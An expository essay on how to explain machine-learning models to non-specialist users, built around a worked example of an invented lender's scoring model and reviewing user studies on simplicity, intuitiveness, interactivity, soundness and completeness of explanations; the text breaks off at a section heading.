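# Simple, intuitive or interactive: how to explain machine-learning systems to their users

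## What is an explanation of a learned model, and what do simple, intuitive and interactive mean?

A learned model is a computer program that gets its rule for turning inputs into outputs from data. A programmer chooses the general form of the rule and supplies past cases, and a training procedure then adjusts the numbers in the rule until its outputs fit those cases reasonably well. Lenders use such models to score applicants, hospitals use them to estimate risk, and streaming services use them to pick the next film. Each input, such as an applicant's income, is called a feature. Some learned models are short enough to write on an index card, but others combine millions of numbers, and even their builders learn little from reading those numbers about why the model produced a particular output.

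That is a practical problem for anyone affected by a system's output. Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, retell the case of a scoring system for schoolteachers whose rating of one teacher changed sharply from one year to the next. The system used only students' test scores. If the school had known that, it could have given the rating less weight. Lenders also have legal reasons to explain their decisions. Vaughan and Wallach cite two American credit statutes and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

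Explanations also help people catch mistakes. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at highest risk. One model was a set of readable rules, and according to one rule asthma *lowered* a patient's risk of death. The records showed this pattern because doctors knew asthma was dangerous and sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. The researchers found the problem only because they could read the model. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent patients with asthma home.

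A data scientist hunting for a bug like that one needs a different explanation from someone who has just been refused a mortgage. Most explanation tools suit the data scientist. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, call this an "expert-centric bias", meaning that the people who build the tools have mostly built them for themselves. It is harder to explain a model to non-specialist users, who use it or are affected by it and have no training in machine learning.

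### A lender's model

Take an invented lender. Its model starts every applicant at a base score of 60, then adds or subtracts points for eight features. Anyone who ends up with 50 or more gets the loan. One applicant's points look like this:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Debt | −22 |
| Missed payments | −14 |
| A loan repaid early | −9 |
| Recent credit applications | −7 |
| Income | +12 |
| Savings | +6 |
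| Years in job | +3 |
| Housing | +1 |

The minuses come to 52 and the pluses to 22, so the score is 60 − 52 + 22 = 30, and the lender turns the applicant down. To keep the arithmetic easy, assume that changing one feature leaves the points for the others alone. (Most learned models are not this tidy.)

In the table, this applicant loses nine points for repaying a loan early, which looks wrong because early repayment suggests a good customer. The model may have been fitted to past profits, which early repayment reduces because a lender earns interest only while a loan runs. The applicant could not guess this from the table.

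### The main forms of explanation

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) use a deliberately broad definition of an explanation: a presentation of some aspect of how a model reasons, functions or behaves, in terms a human can understand. They sorted the explanations they found in the research literature into 14 types, but most explanations for non-specialist users take one of a handful of forms.

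The table above is a *feature attribution*, which gives each feature a number for its share in one output. Anyone can read these numbers directly from the lender's model, but for a more complex model a separate method has to estimate them. One popular method, LIME, creates many slightly altered versions of the applicant, runs each through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the closest versions most. The weights in that sum become the explanation. Another, SHAP, uses the Shapley value from game theory, a way of dividing a team's winnings among its players. Roughly, it adds the features in every possible order, records how much the output changes each time a given feature is added, and averages those changes. Both methods produce estimates, and Vaughan and Wallach warn that some explanation techniques are unstable, giving quite different explanations for two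 nearly identical cases. Even so, feature attribution was the most common form of explanation among the 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 in which Nauta and colleagues found a new explanation method.

*Rules and small trees* describe the model's behaviour in if-then statements. The lender's rule might be to refuse anyone who loses more than 20 points for debt and has also missed a payment. A tree arranges such conditions as a short series of yes-or-no questions. Sometimes the rules are the model, as with the pneumonia rule about asthma. In other cases they are trained to imitate a more complicated model and can be wrong about what it does. The lender's rule fits this applicant, but it would wrongly predict refusal for someone with similar debts and a large enough income.

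A *counterfactual explanation* describes which change of input would have changed the output. If this applicant had lost 2 points for debt rather than 22, the score would have been 50 and the lender would have approved the loan. There is usually more than one counterfactual, so someone has to choose which to show. A clean payment record alone would have brought the score only to 44, but a clean record and no early repayment would have brought it to 53. Sokol and Flach (2019) point out in *Explainability Fact Sheets* that a bank's customer can act on a counterfactual about the number of open loans but not on one about age. A customer can't undo an early repayment either. Vaughan and Wallach expect a person refused a loan to prefer a counterfactual that shows what they can do next, though the same explanation may be of little use to a data scientist who is debugging the model.

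Other explanations work by *example*. The lender could show the applicant a few past customers with similar figures and what happened to them, a typical successful application, or the training cases that most influenced this score. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020) suggests that experts may want to see a model's internal parameters, while a lay audience may prefer relevant cases.

Finally, an explanation can be a *plain-language account*, such as "Debt and missed payments cost this applicant 36 points, more than income and savings could make up." Programmers used to produce such sentences from templates, but a language model can now write them and adjust the wording to the reader. Paterakis and colleagues report that, in early user studies, people often preferred explanations from language models to simple baselines or to no explanation. Preference is a weak test, though, because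 a fluent paragraph can misreport the lender's model in ways that a table copied directly from the model can't.

### One output or the whole model

All of the lender's explanations so far, except for the rule, concern a single applicant. Researchers call an explanation of one output *local* and an explanation of the whole model *global*. In Nauta and colleagues' notation, *f* is the model, *x* is one person's data, and *f(x)* is the output. An explanation method *e* can produce a local explanation, *e(f(x))*, or a global one, *e(f)*. When the model is simple enough to be its own explanation, *e* and *f* are the same. Sokol and Flach add a middle level for explanations that cover a group, such as all applicants under 25.

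It is easy to mistake an explanation of one decision for an explanation of the whole model. Our applicant might tell a friend that early repayment lowers a score by nine points. That was true for the applicant, but it might lower the friend's score by four points or not at all. The table covers only one case and doesn't show how the points vary from person to person. Most of the methods that Nauta and colleagues reviewed explain single outputs. These explanations suit someone who wants to know why the lender refused a particular loan, but they are less helpful to a regulator, or to a journalist who wants to know how the lender treats people with little savings.

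### Soundness and completeness

An explanation can be easy to read and still be wrong about the model, or be accurate but leave most of the model out. Soundness is how true an explanation is of the model, and completeness is how much of the model it covers. Nauta and colleagues use courtroom language for the two, describing soundness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth".

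Suppose the lender sends a letter that gives only two reasons, debt (−22) and missed payments (−14). Both statements are true, so the letter is sound, but it is far from complete, even as an account of this one score. The effects of the eight features, counting increases and decreases alike, add up to 74 points, and the letter accounts for 36 of them, about half. An applicant who subtracted 36 from 60 would get 24, which is not the score. Suppose instead that the letter lists all eight features but shows early repayment as a plus, because the writer assumed the minus was a mistake. That letter covers every feature but is unsound, and most readers would find it more reasonable than the correct one.

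Researchers can test soundness without asking users. The simplest test is to change a feature and rerun the model. For example, they can set missed payments to zero and check that the score rises by 14. They can also scramble the model's internal numbers and see whether the explanation changes. If it doesn't, it never depended on the model. Passing this test proves little, because an explanation can change and still be wrong. To test completeness, researchers can measure the share of cases to which an explanation applies, or how often a stand-in such as the two-part debt rule gives the same answer as the model.

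Researchers use these terms differently. Nauta and colleagues call soundness "correctness", and they treat agreement between a stand-in's outputs and the model's as a kind of completeness. Sokol and Flach treat much the same agreement as a measure of soundness, so two papers can report the same number under different names. The distinction between soundness and completeness is still usable, and experimenters have varied the two separately to see which one people miss more.

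Neither is the same as *plausibility*, which is how reasonable an explanation looks to a person. The asthma rule looked absurd but was sound, because the model did work that way. When an explanation looks odd, the fault may be in the model or in the explanation method, and a person can't tell which from the explanation alone.

### Where the three criteria come from

Simplicity, intuitiveness and interactivity come from several sources, and no framework in this literature seems to present them together as the three criteria for a good explanation.

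*How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?* (Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann, 2021) traces research on the questions people ask a system to the computer scientists Brian Lim and Anind Dey. They sorted what users want to know into types: why the system did something, why it did not do something else, how it works, and what it would do if conditions changed. A fixed display can answer some of these questions in advance, but it can't cover every change a user might ask about.

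Another source is the study of how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own hunches about what makes an explanation good. Miller found that everyday explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. They are also selective, since people pick one or two causes out of many, and social, since people transfer knowledge to each other based on what each believes the other already knows. Miller also found that people judge explanations partly by simplicity and by how well they fit existing beliefs. Simple, intuitive and interactive can all be recognised in these findings, although Miller does not present them as a set.

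The idea that an explanation should allow follow-up questions comes partly from the same work. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) connect it to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for conversation, under which speakers should be truthful, relevant and clear, and offer no more than the listener needs. They note that listeners who are given an explanation of something they already understand may start to doubt that they understood it. Paterakis and colleagues also list follow-up questions as a mark of an effective explanation.

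The American standards agency, NIST (2021), sets out four principles for explainable AI, none of which is about interaction. NIST says that a system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, that individual users should be able to understand these explanations, that the explanations should correctly reflect how the system produced its output, and that the system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for. NIST distinguishes whether an explanation is understandable from whether it is accurate, much as researchers distinguish plausibility from soundness.

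The closest thing to a full set of criteria is probably the list of 12 properties by Nauta and colleagues. Three of them, "compactness", "coherence" and "controllability", correspond fairly closely to simplicity, intuitiveness and interactivity. The other nine include correctness and completeness. Sokol and Flach's similar list of 11 usability requirements includes parsimony, coherence and interactiveness. Simplicity, intuitiveness and interactivity are therefore only some of the criteria on these lists, and they don't cover soundness, so an explanation could meet all three and still be false.

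### Simplicity

Simplicity is how little a person must read and hold in mind to use an explanation. The easy way to measure it is to count the features in an attribution, the lines in a set of rules or the questions in a tree. The lender's table scores eight, and the two-reason letter scores two. For a counterfactual, researchers count how many things have to change. A counterfactual that changes only debt is simpler than one that changes both missed payments and early repayment.

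Counting the items in an explanation is an incomplete measure of its simplicity, because some items are harder to understand than others. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the complexity of defining new concepts, which the reader has to learn, from that of repeating the same variables. If the lender grouped debt and missed payments under the label "repayment strain", the table would be one line shorter, but the reader would have a new concept to learn. Whether that makes the table simpler has to be tested by experiment, so some researchers time their readers as well as counting lines. They want to measure cognitive load, the mental effort that using an explanation takes, but length is easier to record.

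Psychologists often use "simple explanation" in another sense, to mean one that cites fewer causes. Miller describes a 1993 experiment by Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall in which participants heard about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. They preferred a single cause (she is pregnant) to three separate ones (she has stopped exercising, has mononucleosis and has a stomach virus). The pregnancy explanation is shorter, but it appeals because one cause accounts for all three symptoms. The lender has no such cause to cite. Eight features produced the score, so a letter that names only one is shorter but doesn't account for the other seven.

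A simple model does not guarantee a simple explanation. A weighted sum is among the simplest models, but nobody could hold one with a thousand features in mind. According to *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018), the long lists of feature scores that developers find useful for debugging are likely to overwhelm everyone else.

### Intuitiveness

People call an explanation "intuitive" in two distinct senses. It may agree with what they already believe, or it may use a form and vocabulary they already know.

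The form of the lender's table is intuitive, because anyone who has had a school test marked knows what it means to start from a total and lose points. But at least one line of its content, the one about early repayment, goes against common sense. A designer who wanted to make the table "more intuitive" could redraw it as a bar chart, keeping the content the same, or could change the content by removing the early repayment line without telling users.

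Researchers measure agreement with belief by comparing an explanation with what people expected. They might ask experts beforehand which features ought to matter, or have people mark the relevant words in a text, and then score the overlap with what the explanation method picked out. This approach is popular. Nauta and colleagues found 73 papers that introduced a method and tested exactly one of their 12 properties with numbers, often this one. But a high score may show only that the model and the experts agree, and an accurate explanation of a badly flawed model would get a low score.

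Familiarity of form has no standard measure. Nauta and colleagues include a property for presentation format, "composition", but the main automated test they found for it checks whether an artificially generated explanation looks like a real sample, which would not help in judging a loan letter. Researchers mostly have to ask people or watch them. *Sibyl* (2021) was a tool that explained a risk model to child-welfare screeners. Its designers learned that the screeners wanted information in their own language and format, with "risk and protective factors" instead of positive and negative features. The screeners also got confused when a factor had no clear bearing on risk, even though the model was simple. Changing the labels is easy and doesn't affect the soundness of the explanation. A factor that makes no sense to the user is harder to fix, because the problem is in the model itself.

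### Interactivity

An explanation is interactive if the user can do more than read it. In the mildest form, the user *chooses what is shown*, by sorting, filtering or asking for more detail. The lender's letter might list only the four largest factors and leave out housing, even if that is what the applicant is worried about. Sokol and Flach use almost this case to show the limits of a fixed explanation. On a screen, the applicant could open the full list, see that housing added one point, and stop worrying about it.

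A user can also *change the inputs or the model*. An applicant who moves a slider for debt until the score passes 50 is producing counterfactuals by hand, and learns how the current model behaves. Changing the model is usually a job for the lender's staff. If they decided that the penalty for early repayment was unfair and removed it, this applicant's score would rise from 30 to 39, which is still a refusal. The two activities look alike on a screen, but only editing the model changes the results for other applicants.

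The user can also ask questions, in writing or aloud, such as "Why did you refuse me and not my brother?" or "What if I wait a year?" This is the closest form of interaction to Miller's picture of explanation as a conversation. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu, 2024) surveyed 53 publications that involved users and found only two systems that people could converse with, both of them chatbots. Interfaces where users pressed buttons or picked options were far more common. However, the search stopped in May 2022, before chatbots built on large language models were widely used, so the proportions must be different today.

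Researchers usually measure interactivity by noting what the interface allows, as Nguyen and colleagues did, or by recording how long people use it and which controls they touch. Nauta and colleagues found only one automated test, in two of 361 papers. It checks whether explanations improve after a person gives feedback, which is useful to a developer but is a poor measure of how much power the user has. No scale exists for comparing the interactivity of a slider with that of a chatbot.

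### What user studies measure

None of these measurements shows whether an explanation helped anyone. Researchers run user studies to find that out. Of the papers Nauta and colleagues reviewed that introduced a new explanation method, only 22 percent tested it on people, and a third offered just a few convincing-looking examples.

Studies of explanations can measure *objective understanding* or *self-reported understanding*. Researchers measure objective understanding with questions that have right answers. Lage and colleagues gave their participants three such tasks. In the lender example, these would be predicting the model's decision for a new applicant, checking whether a suggested decision is the one the model would give, and judging whether that decision would still be correct if one input changed, say if the missed payments disappeared. These tasks help researchers learn about a person's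 *mental model*, the idea of how the system works that the person uses to predict what it will do. Self-reported understanding is easier to measure, since it takes only a questionnaire, but it's less reliable because people tend to overrate how well they understand things, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

Other studies measure trust and satisfaction, again mostly by questionnaire. Some measure whether a person working with the model makes better decisions than the person or the model alone, and how often people show *over-reliance*, which means following the model's output when it is wrong. Studies also measure how much time and mental effort explanations require.

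An explanation can improve one of these outcomes without improving the others. Vaughan and Wallach describe a 2018 experiment they ran with colleagues, in which participants predicted apartment prices with a model's help. The researchers measured how well participants could guess the model's output, how closely they followed it, and whether they noticed when it had made a large mistake. The presentation that helped most with guessing was not the one that helped most with catching mistakes. Paterakis and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of user studies that found inconsistent results for trust, usability, understanding and performance, and attributed the inconsistency mainly to differences in method.

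Researchers also measure some outcomes more often than others. Nguyen and colleagues found that about 60 percent of their 53 publications assessed qualities of the system such as its effectiveness, or users' trust and satisfaction. Some 36 percent assessed users' understanding or learning, and 30 percent what users were able to do. Nearly all the publications tested the whole system at once, so it is hard to know how much the explanation contributed to the results. Critics of user studies, cited by Nauta and colleagues, also worry that participants tend to prefer explanations that are simple and close to what they expected over ones that reflect the model better. People asked which of the lender's letters they like best may well choose the one with the early repayment in the wrong column.

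### How the criteria can conflict

Simplicity and intuitiveness conflict when a true reason is surprising. For example, an applicant needs another line or two about the interest the lender loses before the nine points for early repayment make sense. Simplicity and interactivity conflict because the applicant has to learn every slider, menu and question box, and using them takes longer than reading two sentences. Intuitiveness and interactivity conflict because an applicant who explores freely may find behaviour that contradicts what they believed about credit, and a designer who wants to spare them the confusion will be tempted to leave out the controls that reveal it.

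## Do shorter explanations help people understand a model?

The early case for short explanations came from film recommendations. In 2000, Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl compared 21 ways of explaining predictions from MovieLens, a website that used the ratings of people with similar taste to predict how much someone would like a film. A plain bar chart that grouped the similar people's ratings into good, middling and bad did best. A busier graph that also plotted how similar each of those people was scored lower than no explanation.

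The scores, however, came from asking people how likely they would be to see the film. That measures persuasion, and a chart can persuade someone to see a film without teaching them anything about how the website picked it. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 survey of recommender systems that similarly distinguishes explanations that manipulate trust from explanations that help people choose well. To find out whether shorter explanations help people *understand* a model, researchers need to ask questions that have right answers.

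Psychology gives some reason to expect shorter explanations to help. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in mind at once, and the lender's table has eight rows. But an item can be quite large. Someone who spots the American agencies CIA, FBI and NSA in the letters CIAFBINSA has three items to remember instead of nine. On the other hand, Lage and colleagues suggest that a longer explanation might push people from quick thinking into careful thinking, a distinction they take from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

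### Rules for feeding aliens

In 2019, Lage and colleagues ran six experiments to find out which kinds of complexity in an explanation slow people down. In three of the experiments a system recommended meals to aliens, and in the other three it recommended medicines. The researchers chose aliens so that participants would have to use the explanation instead of what they already believed. Every question was about a different alien. The researchers didn't train a model, but wrote the rules by hand to look like ones a training procedure might produce.

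Here is a small rule set from the study, slightly reworded:

| If the alien or the weather is... | the alien wants... |
|---|---|
| calm, or both nodding and sunny | spices, or vegetables with grains |
| both rainy and grumpy, or calm | dairy or vegetables |

In an invented question that follows the pattern of the real ones, the alien is nodding and grumpy, the weather is sunny, and someone suggests cinnamon and rice. The first line applies because the alien is nodding and it is sunny. The second doesn't, because it isn't raining and the alien isn't calm. So the alien wants either spices or vegetables with grains. Cinnamon is a spice, so the suggestion is fine.

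If it then starts to rain, the second line applies instead of the first, so the alien wants dairy or vegetables. Cinnamon and rice are neither, so the answer changes from yes to no. In the experiments on length, people took longer to answer this kind of what-if question than to predict what the system would recommend, by 14 seconds for meals and 21 seconds for medicines. They also got it wrong more often. This is a problem for the lender's applicant, who mostly wants to know what would happen if something changed.

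The researchers varied the rule sets in three ways. They changed the length, using two, five or ten lines with two or five possible outcomes per line. They added new concepts, which were combinations such as "nodding and sunny" that came up repeatedly. And they repeated the same conditions in more of the lines. For each experiment, they recruited 150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and told them to put accuracy before speed. They then dropped everyone who couldn't answer a set of practice questions, which left 52 to 70 people per experiment.

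This is how much each change added to the time people took to reach a correct answer:

| Change to the rule set | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 second |
| One more outcome in each line | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | +1.9 seconds | +0.9 seconds |

A new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines. The estimates for repetition are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The evidence for length is weaker than the evidence for concepts. Judging by the p-values, the effect of length remains significant after a strict correction for the number of tests only for medicines, although the paper's text says this is true only for meals.

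Naming the new concepts slowed people down. In half the rule sets with new concepts, the researchers defined each concept once and then referred to it by name. In the other half, they wrote out the whole combination every time. The named versions had shorter lines, but people took about 8 seconds longer over them for meals and 13 seconds longer for medicines. Lage and colleagues hadn't expected this. They suggest that people could find the answer in one long line when the combination was written out, but with a named concept they had to find the definition first and then the line that used it.

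This suggests that if the lender merged debt and missed payments into one row called "repayment strain", a term that would be new to everyone, the table would be shorter but might well be slower to use. The result may not apply to concepts that people already know, such as "credit history". Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Ute Schmid and others in which intermediate concepts sometimes made a program quicker to follow when people could recognise them.

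None of the changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. People who had ten lines to read got about as many questions right as people who had two, but they took longer. Lage and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, which asked people to be fast but accurate and so led them to spend more time when the task was harder. Length may still harm understanding, because accuracy fell sharply in pilot studies with a time limit. The participants had also passed a test on the task and were being paid to read to the end, whereas someone reading a letter from a lender may give up partway through.

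People also rated the longer rule sets, and those with more concepts, as harder to use. These ratings may partly reflect how people were paid, which makes them less clear evidence for brevity. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so anything that slowed people down also cut their hourly wage.

An earlier study in 2018, by Menaka Narayanan and much the same team, looked only at how long people took to check a suggested answer against the rules. The later experiments added the prediction and what-if questions, and the ranking stayed the same for all three tasks. New concepts added the most time, followed by length and then repetition. That ranking is probably a more useful guide to writing explanations than the exact number of seconds. If a row in the lender's table adds about as much time as a line in a rule set, which nobody has tested, cutting the table from eight rows to two would save the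 applicant about six seconds.

Layout affected people's speed too. In pilots by Lage and colleagues, people seemed to find rules written as paragraphs harder to follow than a plain list. Colouring the conditions and outcomes differently helped. Lage and colleagues also cite a 2011 credit-scoring study by Huysmans and colleagues, in which people were more accurate with decision tables than with the other forms of model tested. A designer may be able to make an explanation easier to follow without removing anything.

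### Putting a limit on mental effort

If each kind of complexity takes effort to understand, a designer can limit the total effort. In 2020, Ashraf Abdul and colleagues did this for charts with a system called COGAM. It works with a kind of model that can be charted as one curve per feature. For the lender, one chart might show how the points for debt change as debt rises. A curve with several bends takes more effort to read than a straight line because the reader has to follow each stretch separately. Abdul and colleagues counted these visual pieces, checked the count against how long people took to read the charts, and then set the training procedure to keep the count low.

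Making a model's lines straighter might be expected to worsen its predictions. In tests on four datasets and with users, however, Abdul and colleagues found that COGAM could often reduce cognitive load without making the model less accurate, or make the model more accurate without adding to the load. Because COGAM changes the model itself, rather than just drawing its curves as straight lines, the simpler chart is still accurate.

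### Two features or eight

Researchers who study interpretable models often assume that people will understand a model better if it has few features and if they can see its workings. The largest test of brevity, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), examined both assumptions in four experiments with 3,800 people. One of the four was the apartment-price experiment that Vaughan and Wallach describe.

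Participants in the first experiment saw apartments on the Upper West Side of New York, each described by eight features such as floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. A model predicted the selling price, using only floor area and bathrooms for some people and all eight features for others. In each case, some people could see the weights, for example that each bathroom added $350,000 and each square foot $1,000, and others saw only the predicted price. A fifth group had no model. The researchers built the two models to give the same predictions for the apartments used in the main comparisons, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model looked.

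Each person practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve more. For each one they guessed what the model would predict, saw what it did predict, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The final version of the paper, which Goldstein, Hofman and the same colleagues published in 2021, has these averages for the ten ordinary apartments:

| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Gap between their own estimate and the model's | Error in their own estimate |
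|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The first column of figures is the best evidence for short explanations. People who saw two weights predicted the model's output far better than anyone else, with about half the average error of people who saw eight. People who saw all eight weights did worse than people who saw none, even though they could have calculated the model's prediction exactly. Presumably few of them wanted to do eight multiplications in their heads.

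Despite that advantage, people's own estimates were about as far from the model's with the short, visible model as with the long, hidden one, although they would have done better on these apartments by copying the model. Having a model reduced the error in their estimates by roughly $100,000, but how it was presented made little difference.

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice when the model's prediction was badly off. One of them, which the researchers made up, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two surplus bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000, nearly as much as the whole floor area did. The researchers expected people who could see the model's weights to notice this, but those people stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't see the weights. The researchers then ran a second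 experiment with 750 new participants, dividing all the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people, and got much the same results.

In the third experiment the problem disappeared. This time 1,000 people estimated every price before they had seen any model, and could then revise their estimates. This let the researchers calculate a quantity called the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

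Here *u*₁ is the person's first estimate, *m* is the model's prediction and *u*₂ is the final estimate. Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and moves to $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, so the weight is 0.5. People gave about the same weight to the short visible model as to the long hidden one. When people could see their own first estimate, those who could also see the model's weights were no worse at correcting its prices for the overpriced apartments than those who couldn't.

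Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues thought that visible weights might be distracting people from the apartment. They tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 people, who all had the two-feature model. Half got a red warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who could see the weights again did worse at correcting the price than people who couldn't, but there was no significant difference among those who got the warning.

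The researchers call this information overload. That term fits the eight-feature model, but distraction may be a better description, because the fourth experiment used only two weights. Even a very short explanation gives people something to look at besides the case itself, and in this study that was enough for them to overlook a third bathroom.

The experiments covered only one kind of model in one domain, and the researchers point out that people may have found a two-feature model too crude, since they could see six other features that it ignored. The short version also described a simple model completely, whereas most short explanations, like the lender's two-reason letter, describe only part of a more complicated one. The apartment study therefore shows that people can predict a simple model more easily when they can see how it works, but not whether a shortened account of a complicated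 model would help them.

### When longer is easier

A bigger model is sometimes easier to understand. Lage and colleagues cite two papers that report this, including a 2011 user study by Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson. They also cite Todd Kulesza and others, who found in 2013 that people needed fairly complete explanations to form an accurate mental model.

The lender's letter shows how this can happen. Suppose the applicant wants to know what their score would be without the missed payments. The letter lists only debt (−22) and missed payments (−14), so the applicant would subtract 22 from the base score of 60 and expect 38. The correct answer is 44, because the other six features add a total of 6 points. With the full table, anyone can get this right by adding 14 to the applicant's score of 30. The letter is quicker to read, but anyone who has to use it to answer questions about the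 model must guess at what it omits.

So the number of rows isn't much use as a measure until it's clear what the reader needs to do. The applicant can learn roughly why the lender refused from two reasons, but needs more to work out what to change.

### Answers from language models

Most people now meet explanations as paragraphs, of any length, written by a language model. These usually explain the answer rather than how the model arrived at it. For example, a paragraph can correctly explain why a sum comes to 12 without describing what the model did. Studies of these paragraphs can show how length affects careful reading, but they provide less evidence about whether anyone understands the model.

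In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a language model's answers to test questions, along with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations made them even more confident, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. If the same holds for loans, a lender could make a refusal seem better justified by writing a longer explanation.

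In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that shorter answers are not necessarily safer. They gave 24 professionals, from fields such as finance and healthcare, 15 questions adapted from a standard test of critical thinking. Each question came with an answer from ChatGPT, consisting of step-by-step reasoning and a yes-or-no conclusion, and the participants had to say whether the answer was correct. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had introduced an error into the conclusion without changing the reasoning. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers sorted them by length into three groups.

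These are the estimated chances that a participant judged an answer correctly, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answer was wrong | 25% (13–42) | 54% (36–71) | 31% (17–49) |
| ChatGPT's answer was right | 72% (53–85) | 81% (72–88) | 80% (54–93) |

Answer length made little difference when the answer was right. When it was wrong, people did about as well as chance with medium-length answers and clearly worse than chance with short and long ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a medium-length answer may give people enough structure to engage with the reasoning without overwhelming them.

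That may be true, but this experiment is too small to establish it. There were only seven wrong answers, two or three of each length, and each question came with an answer of only one length, so the medium errors could simply have been easier to spot. The intervals for wrong answers are also wide and overlap. The researchers say a follow-up should use short, medium and long versions with the same content, which would settle the matter. Even the "long" answers were only about a paragraph, so the results reveal little about the page of text that a chatbot may produce.

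The type of error matters as well. The reasoning was sound and only the conclusion was wrong, so participants could catch the mistake by noticing that the two didn't match. Some did, including one who wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Others saw sensible reasoning and accepted whatever conclusion followed. Friedman and colleagues suggest separating the reasoning from the conclusion on the screen to make mismatches easier to see. That might help more than changing the word count.

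Evidence from outside the laboratory is plentiful but harder to interpret. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, analysed more than 84,000 conversations about money and health that Americans had with ChatGPT and Gemini between July and October 2025. The researchers, who work at a British consultancy, couldn't ask users whether they had understood, so they took it as a sign of trouble when a user made much the same request again or said that an answer was confusing.

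Overall, longer answers were associated with slightly fewer repeated requests in both subjects. Each extra word lowered the odds of one by about 0.3 percent, or roughly a quarter for every 100 words. In conversations about money, the effect of length depended on how dense the writing was, which Wang and colleagues measured by comparing the number of nouns, verbs and adjectives with the number of connecting words. As answers got longer, people became less likely to say they were confused if the text was loosely packed, but more likely if it was dense. Dense answers were more likely than loose ones to confuse people only once they passed a length somewhere between 150 and 200 words.

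Vocabulary followed a related pattern. Short answers that used a wide range of words went with fewer repeated requests, but the benefit shrank as answers grew longer, and for money questions it was gone by about 600 words. Wang and colleagues warn against treating either crossing point as a general limit. They suggest that readers have a "complexity budget" and can cope with an answer that is long or dense, but struggle with one that is both. This sounds sensible and fits Lage and colleagues' findings on new concepts, although nobody has yet measured such a budget directly.

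Some results go against standard advice on clear writing. In conversations about both health and money, answers with more headings, bullet points and bold type were associated with more repeated requests, though in health conversations they were also associated with fewer complaints of confusion. For money questions, long answers in short words and short sentences were associated with more confusion than long answers in harder prose. One possible reason is that readability formulas measure syllables and sentence length, but not how many conditions and alternatives the reader has to keep track of.

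Users' goals mattered more than any of this. Users trying to learn something about money had about two and a half times the odds of saying they were confused, compared with users who did not have that aim. For users looking up a single fact, the odds were a quarter lower. An applicant who asks why a lender refused a loan is more like someone trying to learn than someone checking an interest rate, and is likely to need more than a one-line explanation.

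These are all correlations, since nobody assigned people to long or short answers, and chatbots may give longer answers to questions that are easier to settle in one go. The signs of trouble are also indirect. Users may ask again because they disliked an answer they understood, and those who were completely lost may have closed the window without asking again. Experiments can avoid some of these problems. One by Siyuan Wu and others in 2026, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that longer dialogues with more information did increase mental effort and made people more inclined to stop using the chatbot.

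Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al. and Friedman et al. both recommend showing less at first and letting people ask for the rest. For the lender, that would mean sending a letter with two reasons and a way to open the full table. The idea is reasonable, but neither team tested it, and it relies on the applicant realising that the two reasons aren't the full explanation.

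## What is lost when an explanation is simplified?

The two-reason letter is short because the lender left out six features. The lender could also write a short letter by describing a simpler model than the one it uses. Suppose it told applicants that it refuses anyone who loses more than 20 points for debt. This rule is easy to remember and gives the right answer for our applicant, who lost 22. But if the applicant paid off enough debt to lose only 19 points, the rule would predict a loan, but the lender would still refuse, because the real score would be 33.

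Leaving parts out makes an explanation less complete, and describing a simpler model makes it less sound. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, point out that a designer can choose how much completeness and soundness to give up. For example, presenting a weighted sum as a set of rules reduces soundness, and showing only a few of the people whose tastes shaped a recommendation reduces completeness.

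### What the lender's letter hides

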